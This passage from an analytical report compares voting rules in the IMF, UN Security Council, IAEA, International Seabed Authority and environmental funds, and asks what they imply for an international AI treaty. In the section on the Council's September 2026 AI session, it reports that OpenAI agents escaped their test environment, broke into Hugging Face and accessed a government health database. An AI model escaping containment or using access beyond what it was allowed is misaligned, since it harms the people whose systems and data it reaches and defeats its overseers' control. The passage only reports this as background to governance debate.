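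The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that the Fund postponed the deadline again in May 2026, to 15 November. The same decision gave more time to members that had not yet accepted their increases from the 2010 agreement. Two such members remained in October 2025 (IMF, 2025).

Attention has therefore turned to the seventeenth review, due to finish in 2028. Nordquist and Christoph expect that ending it without a new formula and new shares would look illegitimate. *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (IMF 2026) reports that members disagree over whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards and have agreed to work on a new one. The principles call for shares that better reflect the world economy, but also for protecting the poorest members and avoiding "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

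*Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (The Rio Times, October 2026) reported that the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's quota share. The G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) gave the US position that the IMF had enough resources and should continue to rely on quotas.

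Gradual change is reasonable, because governments plan around their shares and a sudden loss could turn a creditor against the organization. But each review can change shares only by a limited amount, and reviews often change nothing, so China's gap could outlast the governments now negotiating over it.

### What influence the largest shareholder has on lending

If weighting votes by financial contribution gave creditors only a fair say over how their money was used, loans would depend on borrowers' finances and the quality of their policies. Several studies have tested whether loans also depend on borrowers' close ties to the United States.

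Strom Thacker's 1999 study of 87 developing countries between 1985 and 1994 used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure political closeness to the United States. Governments that moved toward the American position were more likely to get an IMF loan. Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen's 2007 study examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. In these letters, governments set out the policies they promise in return for IMF money. Closer allies of the United States faced fewer conditions, especially before elections.

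A correlation between voting with Washington and receiving fewer IMF conditions does not prove that one causes the other. Governments that vote with Washington may also run their economies in ways that the IMF likes, and so need fewer conditions.

A 2015 study by Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland used a better measure, temporary membership of the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's members serve two-year terms, and a government becomes more useful to the great powers while it has a seat. Regional groups rotate many of these seats by custom, so holding one is only weakly related to a country's finances. Across up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008, Council members received about 30% fewer conditions. An earlier study by the same researchers, covering 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that temporary Council members received more World Bank projects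 but not larger loans.

There is good evidence that politics affects lending, but weaker evidence that vote weights are the reason. Loan decisions need a majority, and the United States has 16.5% of the votes, so it cannot approve or block a loan alone. Its influence may also come from having the world's main reserve currency, close contact with staff in Washington and the option of withholding money. Other large shareholders may want to reward the same governments.

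Randall Stone argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the IMF runs on two sets of rules. The formal rules apply in ordinary times. When the US government considers its vital interests at stake, the other members tolerate informal American control because they want the United States to stay committed to the institution. If he is right, moving a few percentage points of votes to China or India would change less than either side in the quota debate supposes.

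Some of that pressure comes through public statements rather than votes. In October 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the IMF must speak up about policies that distort trade "or risk being sidelined". IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports that Bessent also called the planned end of World Bank lending to China a milestone.

### Borrowers with few votes

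In the year to April 2025, 48 countries drew loans from the IMF. Together they have 5.9% of the votes, less than Japan or China alone. Argentina drew SDR 9.8 billion, more than a third of the total, and has 0.66% of the votes. Davies and Campos (2019) reported for Reuters that the United States had roughly 25 times as many votes as Argentina, and the ratio was the same in 2025.

Ethiopia is a starker case. It drew SDR 1.2 billion in the same year, about four times its quota. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that the country, with more than 130 million people, has 0.09% of the votes. Its quota is 0.06% of the total, and basic votes account for the difference.

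Borrowing from the IMF reduces a member's votes on a few questions, such as whether to waive the normal limits on borrowing or to bar a member from the IMF's money. Under the treaty, a member loses one vote on these questions for every SDR 400,000 it owes on loans from the IMF's general resources, counting debt only up to the size of its quota. Argentina owes far more than its quota, so it would lose the maximum, nearly 8,000 of its 33,325 votes. Creditors whose currencies the IMF has lent out gain votes in the same way.

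A loan's conditions can determine whether a government cuts fuel subsidies, raises taxes or lets its currency fall. People in Argentina and Ethiopia live with the results, while a taxpayer in a creditor country will rarely notice them. A government about to run out of money to import food or medicine has little choice but to accept the conditions, because there is no other institution like the IMF. This weakens the defense that borrowers consent.

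A better defense of the system is that creditors could become borrowers. Britain borrowed from the IMF in 1976, and Greece, Ireland and Portugal did so after the 2008 financial crisis. A creditor that expects to need a loan has a reason to keep the terms fair. That reason is weak for the United States, Japan and Germany, which have not needed such a loan for decades and together have 28% of the votes.

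Borrowers could have more say without holding a majority. There is a lot of room between 6% and 50%, and the investment guarantee agency adopted full parity. A more modest change would keep creditors in control of how much to lend, but require separate consent from borrowing members, who live under the loan conditions, for general rules on what kinds of condition are acceptable.

### If votes followed compute

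An AI body could copy the IMF and base votes on a measurable contribution, such as each member's share of frontier compute. The IMF's record suggests that the method of updating the shares would matter as much as the formula.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, capacity would grow roughly 400-fold in the 61 months that the 2010 quota reform took to go from agreement to effect.

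When the world's total compute doubles every seven months, about 70% of it is less than a year old, so each member's share depends mostly on how many chips it bought recently. Shares stay the same if all members grow equally fast, but a country with 5% of the world's compute that received 30% of the new chips would have about 22% after one year. If its votes took five years to catch up, it would have reason to leave or to demand a separate deal, as rising economies have done at the IMF.

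Old data would make the problem worse. In September 2025, the IMF updated the inputs to its quota formula with data that ran only to 2023 (IMF 2025). A two-year lag does little harm for GDP, but two-year-old compute figures would show less than a tenth of the world's current capacity.

The EU's population test works better in this respect, because the Council updates the figures every year and no state can veto the result. An AI treaty could apply its formula automatically too, perhaps using a two-year average and a limit on how much a share may change in a year. The founders would have to agree to this at the start, because a host state with a veto over later changes would have a strong reason to use it once its share began to fall.

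If votes were updated automatically each year to match members' chips, the rule would reward states for racing to build, which would be perverse in a body meant to keep that race safe. If small members had basic votes, the treaty should set them as a percentage of all votes. A fixed number of basic votes that started at 11% of the total, as at the IMF, would fall to about 0.03% once compute had grown 400 times.

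## The veto in the UN Security Council

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto in the UN Security Council because they are permanent members under the UN Charter. Each keeps its veto whatever happens to its population, economy or army, whereas the American veto at the IMF depends on the country's share of the votes.

### Nine votes and no permanent member against

The General Assembly elects the Council's other ten members for two-year terms. Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each of the 15 members one vote and requires nine votes for a decision. On matters of substance, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

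Read literally, this phrase requires all five to vote yes. The Council settled on a looser reading, as Sievers and Daws (2020) describe in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Spain, after pointing out that a no vote would defeat it, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice. A permanent member can therefore let a proposal through without endorsing it. In January 2020 four of the five abstained on a resolution on aid deliveries to Syria, which passed with the votes of France and the ten elected members. In 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East conference with the votes of the elected members alone.

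Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains that the veto doesn't apply to procedural matters, so any nine members can put an item on the agenda. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) describes Russia objecting to the agenda of a meeting on Iran. Russia could not veto it, and the meeting went ahead. In 1945, however, the great powers declared that they could veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural. The Council has rarely let a member use this "double veto".

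Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. This duty does not cover votes on sanctions or force, and the Council has long neglected it even where it applies. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine.

### What the power indices give

The usual calculation ignores abstentions and counts every member as voting yes or no. A proposal then passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members support it. The number of ways to choose four or more members out of ten is

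210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848

Each permanent member is decisive in all 848 of these winning coalitions, because it could defeat the proposal by switching its vote to no. An elected member is decisive only if exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 9! ÷ (3! × 6!) = 84 ways. The 15 members therefore have 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 swings in total.

Each elected member has 84 swings, and in each swing eight other members vote yes. Its Shapley-Shubik index is therefore 84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or 0.19%. The permanent members share the rest equally.

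| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ten elected members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings | 848 | 84 | 840 |
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% | 16.5% |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| Penrose measure | 5.2% | 0.5% | – |

A permanent member has ten times an elected member's power on the Banzhaf index and 105 times on the Shapley-Shubik index. The second ratio is so high because an elected member is pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members, which happens in few random orders.

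Both ratios exaggerate the gap, because the calculation treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto. Suppose instead that every member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. A permanent member could then change the result by switching between yes and no in 2.3% of cases, and an elected member in 1.1%, so the ratio falls from ten to about two. When permanent members abstain, a sponsor has to find more of its nine votes among the elected members. Any seven elected members can also block a proposal by not voting yes.

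If each of the Council's 15 members voted yes or no by coin toss, a resolution would pass in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, or 2.6%. In practice, the Council adopts dozens of resolutions a year because sponsors negotiate before they call a vote.

### The bargain of 1945

The great powers first had to agree on a voting threshold for a Council of 11 members. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference work by Sievers and Daws, reports that Britain and China proposed two-thirds, while the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a simple majority. The British objected that a simple majority of six would require only one vote beyond those of the five permanent members, leaving the elected members with very little influence. The powers settled on seven votes. Two permanent members, Britain and China, had therefore argued for a supermajority themselves, although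 Forethought attributes it to the insistence of everyone except the permanent members.

Fifty states then met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to complete the Charter. Many of the smaller ones disliked the veto, and Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led the opposition. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and keeping it for sanctions and force. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, told the other delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy. The committee approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

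The small states accepted the veto because they expected the alternative to be an organization without the great powers, or no organization at all. They had already seen the League of Nations operate without several great powers. The United States never joined, Japan, Germany and Italy left, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. The small states consented under heavy pressure, but in return they got a General Assembly that could discuss almost anything and an assurance that no permanent member could veto discussion in the Council.

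Article 108 of the UN Charter, which governs amendments, protects the veto because each permanent member can block the removal of its own veto by not ratifying. Amendments that leave the veto alone can pass even when permanent members initially oppose them. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965.

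### The case against fighting a great power

The main argument for the veto is that it stops the Council from trying to use force against a great power, which could destroy the Council. The Council has no army, so it can use force only through its members. If a majority could order them to act against the United States, Russia or China, either nobody would obey or the order would lead to a war between great powers, which would probably be worse than the wrong it was meant to correct.

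This argument is convincing, especially now that all five permanent members have nuclear weapons. But it justifies only a veto over force, and perhaps severe sanctions, against a permanent member or an ally that member would fight for. Australia's amendment would have preserved nearly all of that veto.

Most recent vetoes fall outside it. Security Council Report (2026), a research group that follows the Council, counts seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Russia cast four vetoes, the United States three and China one. In 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a text on Ukraine. All ten elected members sponsored the first Gaza draft, which called for a permanent ceasefire. UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) reports a vote of 14 to 1. Russia was at least a party to the war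 in Ukraine, but the Ukraine text ordered no action against it.

In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had 11 votes in favor according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). An early version would have authorized force, but Interfax (2026) reports that the sponsors dropped this provision for fear of a veto. Counts of vetoes miss such changes and also miss drafts that sponsors never submit, so they understate the veto's influence.

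The case most like an AI inspectorate came on September 17, 2026, when Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend for a year the mandate of the UN experts who monitor sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions themselves stayed in force. Russia had ended the equivalent panel for North Korea with a veto in 2024. A panel that writes reports seems unlikely to start a war between great powers.

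A veto could end both panels because their mandates would expire unless the Council renewed them. By contrast, if a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain triggered this mechanism in 2025, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly keep inspectors at work unless the Council voted to withdraw them.

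### Debates after vetoes, and proposals for reform

Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to debate each veto within ten working days. Liechtenstein, a microstate that the League of Nations refused to admit in 1920, led the campaign for this rule. The Assembly met on October 1, the tenth working day after the September 2026 veto on Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

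The debate exposes a government to criticism for its veto, but the Assembly cannot overturn the veto. Vetoes became more common after the rule took effect. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain most of the increase, so the debates may still have some deterrent effect, but it has been too weak to notice. Under a 1950 procedure, the Assembly can also hold an emergency session when a veto blocks the Council, and can recommend measures, including the use of force.

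France and Mexico have proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. This would not require a Charter amendment, but the United States, Russia and China have not agreed to it. Other proposals would change the membership. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats. They argue that the UN must adapt to changes in the world since 1945, according to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Security Council*. The African Union wants Africa to have two permanent seats, with veto power for as long as the veto exists.

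Giving more members a veto would make the Council more representative but less able to act. If each member voted yes or no at random with equal probability, a resolution would pass at most 1 time in 32 with five vetoes and 1 time in 2,048 with 11. Adding permanent seats without a veto would avoid this problem but keep the existing inequality between members with a veto and those without.

### What an elected seat is worth

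Elected members have little power on either index, yet other governments will pay for their support. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid that developing countries received while on the Council with the aid they received in other years. US aid rose by 59% during a country's term and UN aid by 8%. In years when the Council seemed especially important, judging by newspaper coverage, US aid rose by 170% and UN aid by 53%.

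Aid rose around the time a country was elected to the Council and fell back soon after its term ended, so the increase is hard to attribute to some hidden difference between countries. A seat could also attract aid by making a government more visible in Washington, but payment for votes better explains why the increase was much larger in important years.

The Security Council's voting rules give the United States a reason to buy votes. It can block a proposal alone but needs eight other votes to pass one. Those votes are useful even when a rival is certain to veto the proposal, because they force the rival to do so in public. Rotation makes buying votes cheaper, because a donor has to win over only a few governments at a time. An AI council with rotating seats would have the same weakness.

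### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material, and its inspectors would look for secret atomic work. Once these controls were working, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up. Baruch insisted that violators face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

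The Soviet Union refused. Seven of the Council's 11 votes could pass a decision, and only Poland reliably sided with the Soviet Union, so the veto was its only protection. Without it, the United States and its friends could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, possibly by war. Moscow also objected that it would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, with the veto left intact.

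In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin wanted his own bomb and might well have refused any plan, so the veto clause was probably not the only reason the American plan failed.

Insisting on punishment without a veto still seems to have been a mistake. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had drafted the original plan, thought the clause would look to Moscow like an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance against it. His committee had relied on warning. If a state seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know and have time to respond, with or without a vote. That December, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said the veto need not apply to the inspectors' daily work. The two sides still disagreed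 about what the inspectors could do, but they were much closer to agreeing on inspection without a veto than on punishment without one.

### Vetoes and compute

Permanent seats on the Council do not match the distribution of frontier compute well. The United States and China have vetoes and far more compute than any other country. Russia, Britain and France have vetoes but host little compute by comparison. Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates host or are building large data centers but have no veto. If the Council were in charge of AI inspections, Russia could block an inspection in the Emirates, but the Emirates could not.

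Limiting the veto to the two main hosts would make a considerable difference. Suppose an AI council had 15 members and a threshold of nine votes, as the Security Council does, but only the United States and China had a veto:

| | Five vetoes | Two vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the body to act | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Chance that a member without a veto decides a vote | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Members without a veto would be decisive 11 times as often. The two hosts could still protect themselves from any decision. The treaty would have to specify when a state gains or loses a veto as compute moves between states. Otherwise, the list of veto holders might look as dated in eighty years as the Council's does now.

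### The Council's AI session in September 2026

On September 23, 2026, France, as president of the Council, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, describes this as the first Council meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, the prime minister of Australia, which was not on the Council, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health database.

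Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the guests' proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

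The permanent members were divided. France and Britain wanted international rules for AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. China's ambassador warned against rival technology blocs and promoted open-source models. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, with international dialogue based on consensus, according to the Chinese-language news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France and Britain, the two permanent members most in favor of common rules, have little compute to regulate, as does Russia. Nighat Dad, who served on a UN expert panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that the power to slow AI lies with a few companies and their host governments.

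The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the session, concludes that a dedicated Council body on AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. It recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert panels instead. The conclusion is probably right politically, but it is less clear that the law requires such a consensus. The great powers' 1945 statement lists setting up subsidiary bodies as procedural, and in 1959 the Council used a procedural vote to send a fact-finding committee to Laos despite a Soviet vote against it. Nine members could try the same for a body that only studies AI incidents, but they could not make the United States or China give it any information.

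Most of what the company heads asked for does not need the Council's powers. States could agree on testing standards and incident reports in a separate treaty with its own voting rule. The United States and China have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents outside the Council. The veto would matter if a treaty body found a serious violation and referred it to the Council for enforcement, as the International Atomic Energy Agency can. The Council could then act against most states, but not against the United States or China, or any state a permanent member chose to protect.

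## Reserved seats, separate chambers and formulas that combine criteria

Some organizations recognize important states without giving any of them a veto or extra votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guarantees advanced nuclear states places on its board. The International Seabed Authority sorts states into chambers by their interest in mining, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision. Two proposals for reforming the UN would count states, people and money together.

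### Who is "most advanced" at the IAEA

The IAEA's Board has 35 members with one vote each. Under Article VI of its statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board designates the most advanced member from each area not represented among the ten, which brings the designated seats to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with 20 of those seats divided among the areas in fixed numbers. Members elected to those 20 seats can't stand again for the next term, while the Board can designate the same states every year.

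The statute doesn't define "most advanced", and attempts to do so have failed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the arguments through the agency's archives. Egypt said during the drafting that countries claiming superiority should have to prove it. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking states by nuclear generating capacity. A working group tried six measures in 1988, including population, uranium production and financial contribution, and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group set up in 1995 found a fair amount of agreement on which indicators to use but none on how much each should count.

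The Board therefore settles the list by negotiation, and the states already on it have a say in whether they stay. All ten members that the first Board included as most advanced, worldwide or in their area, were still designated members in 1973, by which time West Germany and Italy had joined them. In 1969 the United States acknowledged that the designated seats worked like permanent ones. The Board has occasionally put politics ahead of technology. In 1977 it replaced apartheid South Africa with Egypt, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

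When China joined in 1984, members agreed to raise the number of globally "most advanced" states from nine to ten, which avoided dropping the least advanced of the nine. Mayhew reports that the Board recommended this unanimously and without discussion. China took its seat that year, six years before the amendment entered into force.

### What a designated seat is worth

The designated members started with 13 of the Board's 23 seats in 1957 and now have 13 of 35. Because most decisions need only a simple majority, the 22 elected members can pass them without any designated member's vote. The budget needs two-thirds, or 24 votes if everyone votes, so the designated members can block it if they vote together. They could also stop any meeting by staying away, because the quorum is 24.

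No single state can block a decision by the IAEA Board. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China, both designated members, voted against the resolution, and either vote would have vetoed it in the Security Council.

The design also attracted the states it was built for, with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all joining at the start. But this is weaker evidence for an AI inspectorate than it seems. The five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and at selected sites, so the Board mostly votes on inspecting other countries. An AI inspectorate would mostly inspect the states that held its reserved seats, and they would have much more to lose from a vote.

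The elected seats have been far more contentious. Developing countries already wanted more of them when governments were drafting the statute, and two amendments raised the number from 10 to 12 in 1963 and to 22 in 1973. They renewed the campaign in 1977, and in 1999 the General Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. Two-thirds of the membership must accept the change, and by 2025, 68 of the required 120 members had done so. At fewer than two acceptances a year, the remaining 52 would take more than 25 years even if the membership stopped growing. The amendment also requires a list assigning every member to an area, and 90% of those voting in the General Conference must confirm the list. Disagreement over where to put Israel has made any such list extremely sensitive.

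Members that don't belong to a regional group can't stand for the regional seats. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for three decades to join one. It got into the Far East group only after announcing in 2025 that it would run against the Philippines for a seat. Twelve members still have no group. They reasonably complain that they lack even the chance to be elected, although the statute proclaims the sovereign equality of all members.

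Elections can fill reserved seats too. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, sets aside ten council seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, and its Assembly elects the states that fill them. Britain lobbied other members to keep Russia off the council, according to Marine Link's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025). Electing these states lets the wider membership punish misconduct, but it risks leaving out a state whose cooperation the organization needs.

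### The Seabed Authority's four chambers

The International Seabed Authority has an Assembly of all its members, which elects a Council of 36 to make most of the important decisions on mining beyond national jurisdiction. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which revised the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, divides the Council into five groups. The membership below comes from the Authority's *The Council*.

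| Group | Seats | Members in 2026 | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 |
| B: largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | France, Germany, India, South Korea | 3 |
| C: major exporters of the same minerals from land | 4 | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 |
| D: developing states with special interests | 6 | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda | 11, together with the developing states in E |
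| E: members chosen for regional balance | 18 | Mexico, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore and 14 others | 11, for the developing states together with D |

Groups A, B and C are each a chamber. The developing states in D and E form a fourth, with 20 members in 2026. The other four members of group E (Britain, Norway, Poland and Spain) belong to no chamber, so they can block a proposal only by helping to keep it below two-thirds of the vote.

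The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision of substance needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and it is rejected if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Thirteen votes from anywhere in the Council can block a decision, and so can three from one of the small chambers.

The chambers make proposals only somewhat harder to pass. If all 36 members voted yes or no by coin toss, 3.3% of proposals would get two-thirds of the votes, and 2.5% would also avoid being blocked by a chamber. In the Security Council, 2.6% would pass, but the power to block is spread very differently. By changing its vote, a member of a small chamber could have stopped 44% of the proposals that passed, and any other member about 34%. A permanent member of the Security Council could have stopped every proposal that passed there.

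It can also be hard to determine which chamber a state belongs in. A state can qualify for group A if it accounts for more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the relevant minerals. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, points out that the treaty does not specify whether this means 2% of any one mineral or an average across all of them. The Assembly must draw up lists of eligible states before each election, and a state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one.

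### Approval unless the Council objects

The rule is reversed for applications to explore or mine. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each application. If it recommends approval, the Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application is approved. Two members of a four-member chamber can therefore save a project that the other 34 Council members oppose, because the other two members of that chamber are not a majority of it.

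The Council can decide four subjects only by consensus, so any one of its 36 members can block a decision on them. Wolfrum lists these as the sharing of revenue, protection for developing countries that mine the same minerals on land, changes to the seabed treaty, and the detailed rules for mining. The Council's main deadlock has been over the mining rules. AFP's *Deep-sea mining negotiators to meet under Trump shadow* (2025) reports more than a decade of work on them. IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* (2026) describes the Council's session in July 2026, where the rules were still unfinished, some members wanted a pause on mining, and others complained of delay.

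The drafters foresaw this and added a deadline. A state whose nationals intend to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider applications under the treaty's general terms. Nauru, a microstate, made such a request in 2021, and the Council missed the deadline in 2023. The main cause of the deadlock is disagreement over whether mining should happen at all, which no voting rule could remove. But consensus lets either side block the rules, whereas the chamber rule would have allowed a large enough majority to finish them.

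### The empty American seat

Group A must include the state that had the largest economy on November 16, 1994, the day the Convention entered into force, if that state wants a seat. That state was the United States, and the seat would still be reserved for it if China's economy became larger. Wolfrum compares this to permanent membership of the Security Council.

The United States has never joined the Authority. Italy holds one of the Group A seats on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined, and the International Seabed Authority (2026) repeated this condition when it re-elected Italy in July 2026.

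Forethought attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting. That explanation has some basis in the original Convention of 1982, which the Reagan administration refused to sign. *The Law of the Sea Convention and U.S. Policy* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) lists the Authority's decision-making among the American objections. The US delegation had complained that the states most affected by decisions would not have a proportionate voice.

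The 1994 Agreement was meant to answer these objections, and it did so without weighting votes. The United States signed it the day after its adoption. *The U.S. Position on UNCLOS* concludes that the changes met every American objection to the seabed rules. President Clinton sent the Convention and the Agreement to the Senate that October, and in 2007 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approval in *Senate Executive Report 110-9*.

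Approval takes two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. By July 2012, 34 Republicans had declared their opposition, just enough to block the treaty, according to International Business Times' *North Korea, Iran, And America*. More than 25 Republican senators had written that the treaty threatened American sovereignty, according to the ABA Journal's *Governmental Affairs Report*. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on the Law of the Sea Erodes U.S. Sovereignty* objects to a different provision, which would require payments to the Authority from oil and gas far off the American coast.

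Voting is still debated. *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* argues that the United States could still be outvoted. That is correct on most questions, where it would need two allies in its chamber or twelve across the Council to block a decision. But it could block new mining rules alone, because they need consensus. Weighted voting wouldn't necessarily satisfy critics who make this argument, since a large share of the votes gives a veto only if the threshold is high enough.

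So the claim is partly true of 1982 and mostly wrong since 1994. The Senate's own voting rule has done more than any other to keep the United States out. The chambers helped win over the American government and other industrialized countries, and China, India, Japan and Russia are all members. The United States has now begun to promote seabed mining outside the Authority, which makes its absence a more serious failure.

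### Donors and recipients in two environmental funds

The Global Environment Facility, founded in 1991, pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It began under the World Bank's control, and donors and developing countries disagreed over how to make it independent. Donors wanted votes to depend on contributions, while developing countries wanted a system closer to that of the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote.

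Under the 1994 compromise, if consensus fails, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that have given 60% of the money. This double majority resembles the EU's, but uses contributions instead of population. With 186 participants, 112 have to agree, so 75 can block a decision. Donors with more than 40% of contributions can also block one, but no single donor has that much.

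The developing countries and the donors can therefore block each other's decisions. The Facility's Council has 32 members. According to Wolfrum, 18 represent recipient countries and 14 represent the rest. Most members represent a group of countries. Unlike an IMF director, a Council member can cast each country's votes separately, so a small country's vote still counts when it disagrees with the rest of its group.

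The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed to create in 1990, pays developing countries' costs of phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority within each bloc. When all 14 members vote, a decision therefore needs ten votes, with at least four from each bloc, so any five members, or any four from the same bloc, can block it.

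Both bodies usually decide by consensus, and neither has had a deadlock like the one over seabed mining. They have kept donors and recipients together for more than thirty years. The Montreal fund has the stronger claim to have attracted the states it was built for. China and India, which had refused to join the protocol without help with the costs, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

The money probably mattered more to recipients than the seats. But equal blocs gave them some assurance that donors could not rewrite the terms later, and donors kept enough control to keep paying. The arrangement also benefited from donors and recipients wanting much the same result, whereas the United States and China might not want the same result from an inspection of their data centers.

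### Hudson's Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, an American peace activist, campaigned for decades to let the UN General Assembly pass binding decisions under a rule he called the Binding Triad. Each country would vote once, and a proposal would pass only if the countries in favor made up a majority of member states, held a majority of the world's population and paid a majority of contributions to the UN's regular budget. The usual version sets each majority at two-thirds.

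No state would have a veto, since the largest share on any measure is the 22% of the budget assessed to the United States. But two could often block a decision together. The United States and China owe 42% of the budget between them, and China and India have almost 35% of the world's people. The 65 least populous states could also block a decision, as they can under the Assembly's present two-thirds rule.

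The rule is very good at preventing one kind of state from imposing decisions on the others, but a proposal can be blocked on any of the three counts. If the thresholds fell to a simple majority, the United States and China would need at least two more large payers, such as Japan and Germany, to block a proposal. They would be less likely to accept the rule because proposals could pass much more easily against their wishes.

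### Schwartzberg's average

Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, proposed adding up the same ingredients to give each state a single vote weight:

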